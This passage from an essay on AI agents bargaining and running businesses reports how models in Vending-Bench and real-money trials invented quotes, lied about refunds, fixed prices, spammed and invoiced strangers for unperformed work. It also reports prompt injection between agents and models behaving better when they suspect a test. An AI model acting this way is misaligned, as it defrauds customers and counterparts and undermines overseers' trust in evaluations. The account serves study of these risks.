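Other results point towards harder bargaining. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put models in a task where helping others cost nothing and no money was involved. OpenAI's o3 nevertheless wrote about "leverage" and "bargaining position", and 39% of its private reasoning contained plans to withhold help or similar ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 produced none. Nor does a cooperative score guarantee mild bargaining. Affonso found that models which cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when dividing money. (How agents bargain over prices and run businesses is a separate body of evidence.)

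A high score isn't always good for the public either. Two shops that both keep prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result. A model that rewards a partner's restraint and retaliates when the partner defects is behaving in a way that sustains tacit collusion. Buyers need an agent that keeps its commitments to them while competing with other sellers, and a two-player game can't test for that.

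Sellers may also give little weight to buyers' needs when choosing an agent. Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

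## Language-model agents that bargain and run businesses

An agent's honesty is hard to judge in bargaining because people accept some deception there. A buyer who would pay $80 for a used bicycle can say "I couldn't go above $60" without anyone thinking much less of her. But if she makes up another shop that offered her the same bicycle for $45, most people would call that a lie.

### What bargainers let each other get away with

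The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct for lawyers draw the line in about the same place. They forbid false statements of material fact, but a comment adds that "under generally accepted conventions in negotiation" estimates of value and statements about what a client would settle for don't ordinarily count as facts. An invented rival offer is different, and in 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had allegedly made up another tenant's offer of $10,000 a year.

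A bluff about one's own limit does little harm because nobody expects to hear the true figure, but a false claim about a rival's price can mislead because it sounds like evidence. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for a bicycle and the seller would accept anything above $40. An honest negotiation might end at $60, which leaves each side $20 better off. If the buyer falsely claims that another seller has quoted $45, and the seller believes her and matches it, she gains $35 and he gains $5. But if the seller's limit is $50, he tells her to take the other offer, and they lose a sale that would have benefited both of them. Once sellers learn that many quotes are false, they also stop believing honest ones.

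People also expect bargainers to keep their deals and to leave the other side something. Psychologists and economists study the second expectation with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers of less than a fifth of the money, even though they would be better off accepting, and this makes proposers more generous. An agent that accepts any offer above nothing gives proposers no such reason to offer more.

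### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a second-hand market among its staff. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted items in Slack, the company's chat system, and haggled in ordinary language without asking the employees to approve anything. The employees then exchanged the actual goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

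Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, counted, and participants didn't learn which it was until they had filled in a survey. In that run, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

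| Having Opus instead of Haiku | Effect |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

These differences are substantial for a market where the median price was $12. People in the real run sold and bought about 2.7 items each on average, and a Haiku user making that many trades would have been about $14 worse off. In one case an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The price effects may partly reflect Opus's skill at finding good matches, since the agents chose whom to trade with.

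The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. That split is consistent with having no preference, but it is weaker evidence than the fairness ratings, because a test on 28 people would detect a real preference of that size only about one time in six. The ratings make sense because someone who gets $38 for a bicycle ordinarily never finds out that another agent would have got $65, and so has no reason to complain or retaliate.

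Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, while one said to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". These instructions made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, the effect was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggression paid no less. But in the simulated repair market, changing one sentence made GPT-5.1 cheat customers when it had previously been honest. That sentence set the agent's objective, whereas the participants' instructions mostly changed its manner. The question isn't settled, since an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, which Anthropic cites, found that people's prompting affected how well their agents did.

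Agents also made things up when they had nothing to gain. While two of them were arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one said it had been slow to reply because it was busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The false excuse harmed no one, but in a market among strangers, the other side couldn't tell whether a made-up detail was meant to win a discount.

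Project Deal tested agents in a friendly market. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, they spent money their employer had given them, and they would see the other side at work the next day. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The trial shows that agents can find and close deals people are happy with (46% said they would pay for such a service), but it doesn't show how agents inclined to please their principal behave when that principal is losing money.

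### Warmth, dominance and a new kind of trick

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain with each other over consumer products. Some models got their users much better deals than others, and some made mistakes that a person would rarely make, such as agreeing to pay more than the buyer's budget.

To test how an agent's manner affects its results, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, mostly at MIT, held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the gains. An agent can claim a larger share of each deal and still do worse overall, because it gets nothing when talks fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warm agent closes 90% of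 its negotiations and gets 45% of the gains in each deal, while a dominant one closes 60% and gets 60% of the gains. The warm agent ends up with 40.5% of the available gains and the dominant one with 36%.

Some competitors used prompt injection, which means putting text in a message to make the other side's model act against its principal's wishes, for example by revealing the worst deal it would accept. Human bargainers have no convention about this, because it doesn't work on people. The closest equivalent is probably bribing the other side's lawyer, which is much more serious than bluffing.

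### Vending machines in 2026

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and was too accommodating. Staff talked it into discounts, and the shop lost money. The trial followed a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. That simulation has since become the best-known source of evidence on how agents behave in business.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, a model gets $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some of the wholesalers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model to maximise its money and warns that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In at least some of the year's tests, Andon Labs also told it to do "whatever it takes". A second version, the Arena,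 puts several models' machines in the same place and lets the models email each other, but still scores each one separately.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Futurism reported. According to Inc., Claude told a supplier that it bought from nobody else, then cited lower quotes from other distributors that Andon Labs says it had made up. It also lied to customers about paying refunds, and in the Arena it organised a price cartel.

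OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the next Claude model, Opus 4.7, in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to Sam Altman, who had an interest in it as head of OpenAI. Andon Labs later confirmed, however, that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

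The conduct of Anthropic's models didn't steadily improve or worsen. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model, but the model still fixed prices. It once agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it declined to collude, it usually reasoned about getting caught, whereas an older Claude model had written about ethics.

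Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial return to the earlier behaviour. Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In Andon Labs' other, internal business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

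In the July tests, Claude Opus 5 was in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese model, Kimi K3. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how an agreement between them failed.

1. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.
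3. Opus 5 accused GPT-5.6 Sol of manipulation but didn't report it, calling the move competitive rather than fraudulent. It then matched the $2.14.
4. GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulation's "management" and demanded a penalty for Opus 5. Management never intervened in any dispute.

Undercutting by a penny is enough because customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest drink. Suppose they buy 90 bottles a day. If three machines all charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If one machine drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60. Once the others match that price, each makes $19.20. The first machine to cut its price therefore gains $38.10 for each day the others take to respond, then loses 30 cents a day, or more if they start a price war.

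Opus 5 soon became the worst offender. TechFeed reports that it broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which Kimi K3 kept its side while both rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also began wholesaling without being asked, offering competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

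The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm. Breaking a promise to fix prices makes drinks cheaper, just as a Nasdaq dealer who quoted an odd eighth saved investors money. The public's complaint against Opus 5 is that it joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, not that it broke its promises to them. But the broken promises still matter, because an agent that breaks them might also break a promise that deserves to be kept, such as a delivery date.

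### The September models

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of these three newer models colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the message, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. This test excludes honest mistakes, which are common because models often misremember prices. In one case that met it, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's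 prices.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 recorded in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. These acts clearly break bargaining conventions. Some wholesalers in the simulation try to cheat, and a person might feel free to mislead them, but that doesn't excuse keeping a customer's money.

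OpenAI's larger model, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it earned more than any of the others.

### Is it only a game?

A model that recognized its suppliers and customers as simulated may have reasonably concluded that lying to them hurt nobody, much as honest people bluff at poker. Some of the models' reasoning supports this explanation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip paying a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 noted that coordinating prices by message was "allowed in this sim". Only days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic had rated Opus 5 the least deceptive of its recent models, based on its own tests.

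Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can reliably do the same. An agent that mistakes a real company for a test would treat its customers as if they weren't real. Fable 5's record also doesn't entirely fit the explanation, since the model said price-fixing in a simulation would be wrong and then fixed prices in one.

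Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment outside the vending simulations. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. Anthropic reported signs in 43% of audit transcripts that a related model, Mythos 5.2, had treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's conduct, or in which direction.

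A model may lie more in a simulation than it would in a real shop if it treats the simulation as a business game, and less if it treats it as an ethics test. Honest behavior in a simulated shop is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model would behave honestly in a real one.

### Trials with real money

Bottleneck Labs, which builds tests for AI agents, ran one outside a simulation in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). It gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to the payment company Stripe and invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and spammed them. None of the seven models earned any money.

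GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier spent 24 hours running a small app business in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. It lied, sent spam and brought in no new revenue. Andon Labs had not seen that model lie to suppliers in its simulation, but the tasks were very different, so the comparison doesn't show that real money makes a model behave worse. Misconduct does, however, extend beyond simulated customers. Real people received the invoices, although the models may still have suspected a test.

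Andon Labs began a real-money trial on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and had 77 hours to make a profit without human help. The rules included easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and no unsolicited messages to potential customers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 AI-run businesses lost money. Claude's five made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 each. Gemini's made one sale and lost $256 each. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with the smallest loss, $89 per business, though it sold nothing. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable plan, a conclusion that Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

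This trial tests business skill better than restraint, because the ban on unsolicited messages ruled out the spam that Bottleneck Labs had seen, and an agent that hardly trades has few chances to mistreat anyone. Firms that use agents could take a similar precaution by specifically forbidding the obvious abuses before telling the agent to make money.

### Does ruthlessness pay?

If dishonest agents earned more, competition would push firms to use them. The table shows each model's average balance from running the vending simulation alone, alongside its reported conduct, some of which comes from the Arena.

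| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
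| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented quotes, lied about refunds, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices, refused to collude |

The two models that lied least had the best and worst results. General ability probably explains most of the differences between models, so the table can't show how much lying helps. It does show that a model can get the best result without lying.

The head-to-head results don't suggest that ruthlessness helps either. GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each played alone, but beat it in the Arena. Fable 5, the only model that initiated cartels in its Arena games, finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 won the July contest with $11,182, but that was its average balance when it played alone, so it can't be used to judge whether breaking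 agreements was profitable.

Some lies do save money. The false soda quote saved Opus 5.5 up to 35 cents a can, which would come to as much as $700 over 2,000 cans. Refusing refunds also saves money, and TechFeed reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The score is the balance after one year, so it leaves out any customers or suppliers a firm would later lose because of such behaviour.

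Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less, mostly for reasons other than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty. But Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and lying may have helped it do so. Running one model twice, with and without a ban on false statements, would measure the effect of honesty on earnings much better than comparing two models.

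A firm that looked only at the money would have little reason to choose the honest model, because it costs more to run. A simulated year costs $810 in computing fees with GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which did. After those fees, Astra is ahead by only $381, well within the margin of $1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's average.

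## What changes when agents act in large numbers

A buyer who asks forty suppliers for a price is being thorough, but if every buyer does it, suppliers spend much of their time preparing quotes that don't lead to sales. Even honest buyers' agents can weaken the convention, which suppliers depend on, that people ask for someone else's time only when they are fairly serious. People follow this convention mainly because asking takes up their own time too.

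### When asking costs almost nothing

Suppose a buyer needs a part, and each supplier's quote is equally likely to fall anywhere between $1,000 and $1,100. With n quotes, the lowest is on average $1,000 + $100/(n + 1), so one more quote saves the buyer $100/((n + 1)(n + 2)). That saving shrinks quickly, and the buyer stops when it no longer covers the cost of asking. Say that a request costs the buyer $4 of time by hand or 5 cents through an agent, and that each quote costs a supplier $10 to prepare. (All these numbers are invented.)

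| | By hand | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the buyer asks for | 4 | 44 |
| Average lowest price | $1,020 | $1,002 |
| Buyer's cost of asking | $16 | $2.20 |
| Suppliers' cost of quoting | $40 | $440 |

The agent leaves the buyer about $32 better off and costs the suppliers another $400. Each supplier now wins one order for every 44 quotes, so quoting is worthwhile only if the profit on an order of about $1,000 exceeds $440. Most suppliers would stop answering or let software answer. If software cut their costs to 5 cents a quote as well, the extra requests would do little harm. The damage is greatest where only one side can automate, as when a roofer has to look at the roof before quoting a price.

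The evidence from business purchasing is still mostly anecdotal. MarketScale's *AI is now the first gatekeeper in B2B procurement* cites a Harvard Business Review article reporting that firms are getting more requests for quotes without more genuine opportunities. Collab365's *AI is changing how customers choose suppliers*, which dates that article to July 2026, describes the same problem with polished enquiries that don't lead to more sales. Sourcing Innovation, a procurement blog, expects suppliers flooded with requests to either drop the buyer or send automatic replies of uncertain value.

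Business phone lines may be the next place where agents act in large numbers. On November 17, 2026, Google announced that its Gemini assistant can call businesses and wait on hold for users, free of charge in six countries (Rosenberg, 2026, *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*). Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, had already forecast that personal agents would increase call-centre traffic, but it offered no survey or call figures to support this (Rijo, 2026, *Salesforce says personal AI agents will add call center traffic*).

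Hiring provides much better data. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. The average job drew 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. Judging by their clicks, employers seriously considered about 12 of them before and 17 after, so most of the extra applications went unread. An application's chance of winning fell by 55%.

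Language models may not be the only cause. The number of different applicants rose by 46%, while applications per applicant rose by 23%, so the increase came more from new applicants than from the same people applying more often. The increase has been smaller elsewhere, with LinkedIn's chief executive saying that job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic, according to Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that hiring now takes longer, even though applying has become faster.

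### What a letter used to tell an employer

The effort of applying limits the number of applications, and it also shows interest, since an applicant who spent an hour on a letter wanted the job enough to spend the hour. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can signal ability if it is easier for able people than for others, because then only able people find it worthwhile.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it fitted the job post. They measured effort by the time between opening the post and applying. The later figures come mostly from jobs posted after March 2024.

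| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time per application | 88 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Value to employers of a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Effect of one more point on the chance of a five-star job | +1.7 percentage points | none |

A better letter improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Scores also became more spread out, so the value of a single point fell further, from about $9 to about $3.

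Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their letters tailored them better and were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating, so employers could use the letter to judge effort they couldn't see. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI writing tool. Among letters written with it, the relationship between time and tailoring reversed, and the best-tailored letters came from the people who had spent the least time.

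Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets hired by modeling the earlier market without the letters. Employers in the model hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Ratings and other information on the site were a poor substitute for the letters, explaining only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able workers also tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage once employers had little to compare but price. Wages fell by 5%. Workers bore the loss, while employers gained very slightly because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires.

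These results probably overstate what has happened so far, because the simulation makes letters worthless, while real employers still give them some weight. The simulation also leaves out replacements for letters, such as short tests.

Other studies also found that the letters improved, but their findings differ on who benefited. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com and found that access to the writing tool increased callbacks and improved weaker writers' letters the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved letters but did not increase interview invitations, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters care less about. Recruiters placed more value on good human-written letters when they knew that applicants were using language models.

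In Empiricrafting's podcast *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can also make skill easier to see under some conditions. This could happen if the best programmers were also the best at directing a language model. The Freelancer.com results suggest the opposite, at least for short letters about small jobs.

Effort also limits refunds. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, Megan Roszak, a San Francisco executive coach, explains that she used to skip returns because they were annoying. She now leaves them to an agent and has got $250 back. Suppose 100 of a shop's 1,000 customers want to return a $50 item, but the forms deter 60 of them. If agents fill in the forms, refunds rise from $2,000 to $5,000, or $3 more for every customer. The shop can no longer assume that people who complain are unusually upset. But it had been keeping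 money it owed to customers like Roszak, so the loss of this convention partly benefits the public.

### The first offer wins

If a hundred sellers can answer a request within seconds, an agent needs some way to choose among them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents choose, in a market Microsoft built for the purpose. In the main experiments, agents for 100 customers looked for a meal or a home repair among 300 businesses, which also had agents. A customer's agent searched a list, sent messages, received offers and paid. A purchase had value only if it included everything the customer wanted, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

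Agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues found that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose contractors. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food, for much the same reason that stock traders pay for faster microwave links.

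The size of this bias doesn't by itself show how much customers lose. A related test of search-result order used identical businesses. If the competing offers were identical too, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. Another experiment gives stronger evidence of harm. When the list of businesses grew from three results to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable ones and then accepted their early offers.

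Businesses in the experiment could also cheat in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden instructions often led agents to send every payment to the cheating business. All these models are at least a year old, so the exact rates may no longer hold. Businesses still have an incentive to cheat, though, because they can repeat a trick that works on one agent on a million others at no extra cost.

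### Bots in prediction markets

In prediction markets, large numbers of automated traders already compete with ordinary people. On Polymarket, one of the largest, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A public ledger records every trade, so researchers can see which traders make money.

In Bloomberg's *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino analysed every account active from the start of 2025. The typical bot made 89 trades per active day, compared with 2.2 for other accounts. Bots as a group made $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount.

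Some of the gap in activity follows from how bots were defined. Silverman and colleagues counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 trades in total, so a very busy person could be counted as one. Most bots lost money, and most of the profit went to 823 accounts that each made over $100,000.

Joshua Della Vedova, the finance professor who devised this definition, studied 222 million trades. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The bots profited because they paid less for their contracts. A trader who is right 51.3% of the time loses money if the average contract costs 53 cents, while one who is right 49.9% of the time profits at 48 cents.

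About 70% of the bots' advantage came from timing. They bought more than eight days before the outcome on average, whereas casual traders bought about three days before, when prices had already moved. Buying days earlier doesn't require microsecond speed, so a person could do it too, but few people have the patience to watch hundreds of markets for a good price. The effort required had mostly protected ordinary bettors from such competition, as it once protected slow stock dealers.

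Some bots do rely on speed. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens costs 55 cents and the opposite contract costs 42 cents, anyone who buys both for 97 cents is certain to get a dollar back. Such gaps close quickly. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) explains that closing them brings prices back into line, which helps anyone who reads the prices as forecasts. According to Chepkova's *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (2026), the study estimates that this and similar arbitrage earned traders about $40 million on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. That sum may overlap with the profits in the other two studies, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

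Most of these bots probably aren't language-model agents. Such agents would let people who can't program automate their trades, and one called Polystrat already trades on Polymarket around the clock for its users, according to Chepkova. They might narrow the gap between bots and everyone else. But bargains soon disappear when thousands of agents look for them at once, and most automated accounts already lose money.

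### Many agents, few models

In large markets, individual mistakes usually cancel out, since one buyer pays too much and another too little. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that this happens only if the mistakes are independent and don't lean in one direction. If many agents share a bias, prices stop reflecting what people want.

The effect can be large. Suppose each of n agents misjudges a product's value by about s dollars, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. The error in their average judgement is then about

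s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 10,000 agents make independent errors (r = 0), each with a standard deviation of $5 (s = 5), the average of their errors has a standard deviation of 5 cents. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25 (r = 0.25), the standard deviation of the average is $2.50, and adding more agents hardly reduces it.

Every model tested in the Magentic experiments favoured the first offer, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, so a seller would face that bias whichever of them its customers used. In other ways the models differed a lot. The leading ones treated all positions in a list of search results alike, while one small Alibaba model picked the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. The models also varied widely in how easily a dishonest description fooled them and in how often they cooperated in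 experimental games. Copies of one model are probably much more alike than agents in general, although different instructions would make them differ somewhat.

Similarity between agents also changes how a convention collapses. In the earlier example of a market with 100 people, each group needed to see a different number of breaches before joining in, so the spread could stop partway. Suppose instead that the 97 who hold back all use copies of one model with the same instructions, and each copy starts breaking the convention after seeing four others do so. Three breakers would have no effect, but a fourth would lead all the remaining copies to break it at once, after a long period in which the market had looked healthy.

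### What buyers and sellers could gain

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect congestion, but they also expect large benefits from the same fall in transaction costs. Their paper, *The Coasean Singularity?*, argues that agents will make it much easier to find a trading partner, agree on terms and check that the other side keeps to them. Phone companies profit from the many customers whose contracts don't suit how they use their phones. An agent that compares every tariff would end that. An agent could also start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027, which few people would have the patience to do.

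Some of the benefits need agents on both sides. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question reveals something about them. If employers and applicants agree in advance that their agents will ask every permitted question, asking reveals nothing. Agents could also rank jobs or homes in detail based on what people tell them. That would allow better matching than today's sites, which tend to show everyone the same "best" options and leave many people unmatched.

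Hadfield and Koh add that better-informed buyers would make sellers compete harder on price. In one model they describe, even agents' mistakes can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off. The Magentic results support part of this case. When agents received a list of the three best businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Even with ordinary search, the leading models did better than buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

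The gains are less certain when people's tastes are complicated. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which software searches for a partner using a slightly inaccurate picture of its user. If enough qualities matter, the user does better by meeting two people than by letting the software search through an unlimited number.

Bargaining could also go badly, because people gain from sending a stubborn negotiator and an agent can be as stubborn as its principal likes. Suppose a deal would create $40 of gains. If only one side's agent insists on $28, that side gets most of the gains, but if both insist on $28, there is no deal. Hadfield and Koh call this a possible "race to the bottom".

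### Why it may take years

In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on their paper, Bryan (2025) argues that agents will change the economy more slowly than their abilities suggest. A firm has to explain the task to its agent and make sure the agent really tries to do it. The agent must then cope with other agents, get information from staff who may prefer to hide it, and win the acceptance of customers, suppliers and regulators. Bryan thinks these last steps are the hardest. For example, if two agents write a 20,000-page contract, it is unclear who will sign it.

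He compares this to farming in 1885. A farmer then could have guessed that electricity would light the kitchen and that a car would make it easier to get to market. The tractor and the electric water pump mattered far more, but they needed new ploughs, bigger farms, mechanics and rural power grids, and many of the benefits were still missing thirty years later.

This argument works well for contracts and supply chains but less well for flooding, because nobody needs a supplier's permission to email it or an employer's permission to apply for a job. Google's calling feature works with the phones businesses already have. The harms of easy contact could therefore arrive years before benefits that depend on both sides reorganising.

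### A forecast

The table below is a forecast for the end of 2029, assuming that agents remain nearly free to use and that most markets keep their current rules until the problems appear.

| Convention | Main support | What agents remove | Likely result | Sign that the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for quotes: buyers ask a few suppliers and mean to buy | Time spent asking | Nearly all of that time | Suppliers ignore unknown buyers or reply by software | Suppliers' staff answer as large a share of new buyers' requests as in 2026 |
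| Refunds and returns: customers claim only when it is worth the trouble | Tedium | The tedium, for customers | More claims, then stricter terms or slightly higher prices | Claims rise, but shops keep their terms and prices |
| Held bookings: people hold one table or room and cancel if they can't come | Effort and embarrassment | Both | More duplicate bookings, then more deposits | Late cancellations stay flat without more deposits |
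| Haggling: people settle after a few rounds | Impatience | The impatience | Many more negotiations per sale, and busy sellers refuse to haggle | Agents settle quickly and fixed prices become rarer |
| Job applications: people apply for jobs they want and could do | Time spent writing | Most of that time | Employers rely on tests, referrals and past work | Letters again help to predict who does a job well |
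| Small-investor trading: casual traders mostly face other casual traders | The effort of watching many markets | That effort | Automated accounts take most of the profits | Casual traders as a group stop losing to automated accounts |

The forecasts for job applications and small-investor trading are the safest, because data from Freelancer.com and Polymarket already show much of the predicted change. The forecast for requests for quotes has a clear mechanism, but few measurements support it. The outcome for refunds is uncertain, because a shop that makes returns easy may win customers from one that doesn't. The forecast for held bookings relies on an analogy with ticket queues.

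Haggling is the hardest to predict. Agents might bargain endlessly, or they might find an acceptable price in seconds, which would make it worthwhile to negotiate over things that now have fixed prices. Most people don't haggle over a $30 hotel breakfast, because it would take too long and feel awkward, but neither reason would stop an agent.

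## Charging for, rationing and penalising what software makes cheap

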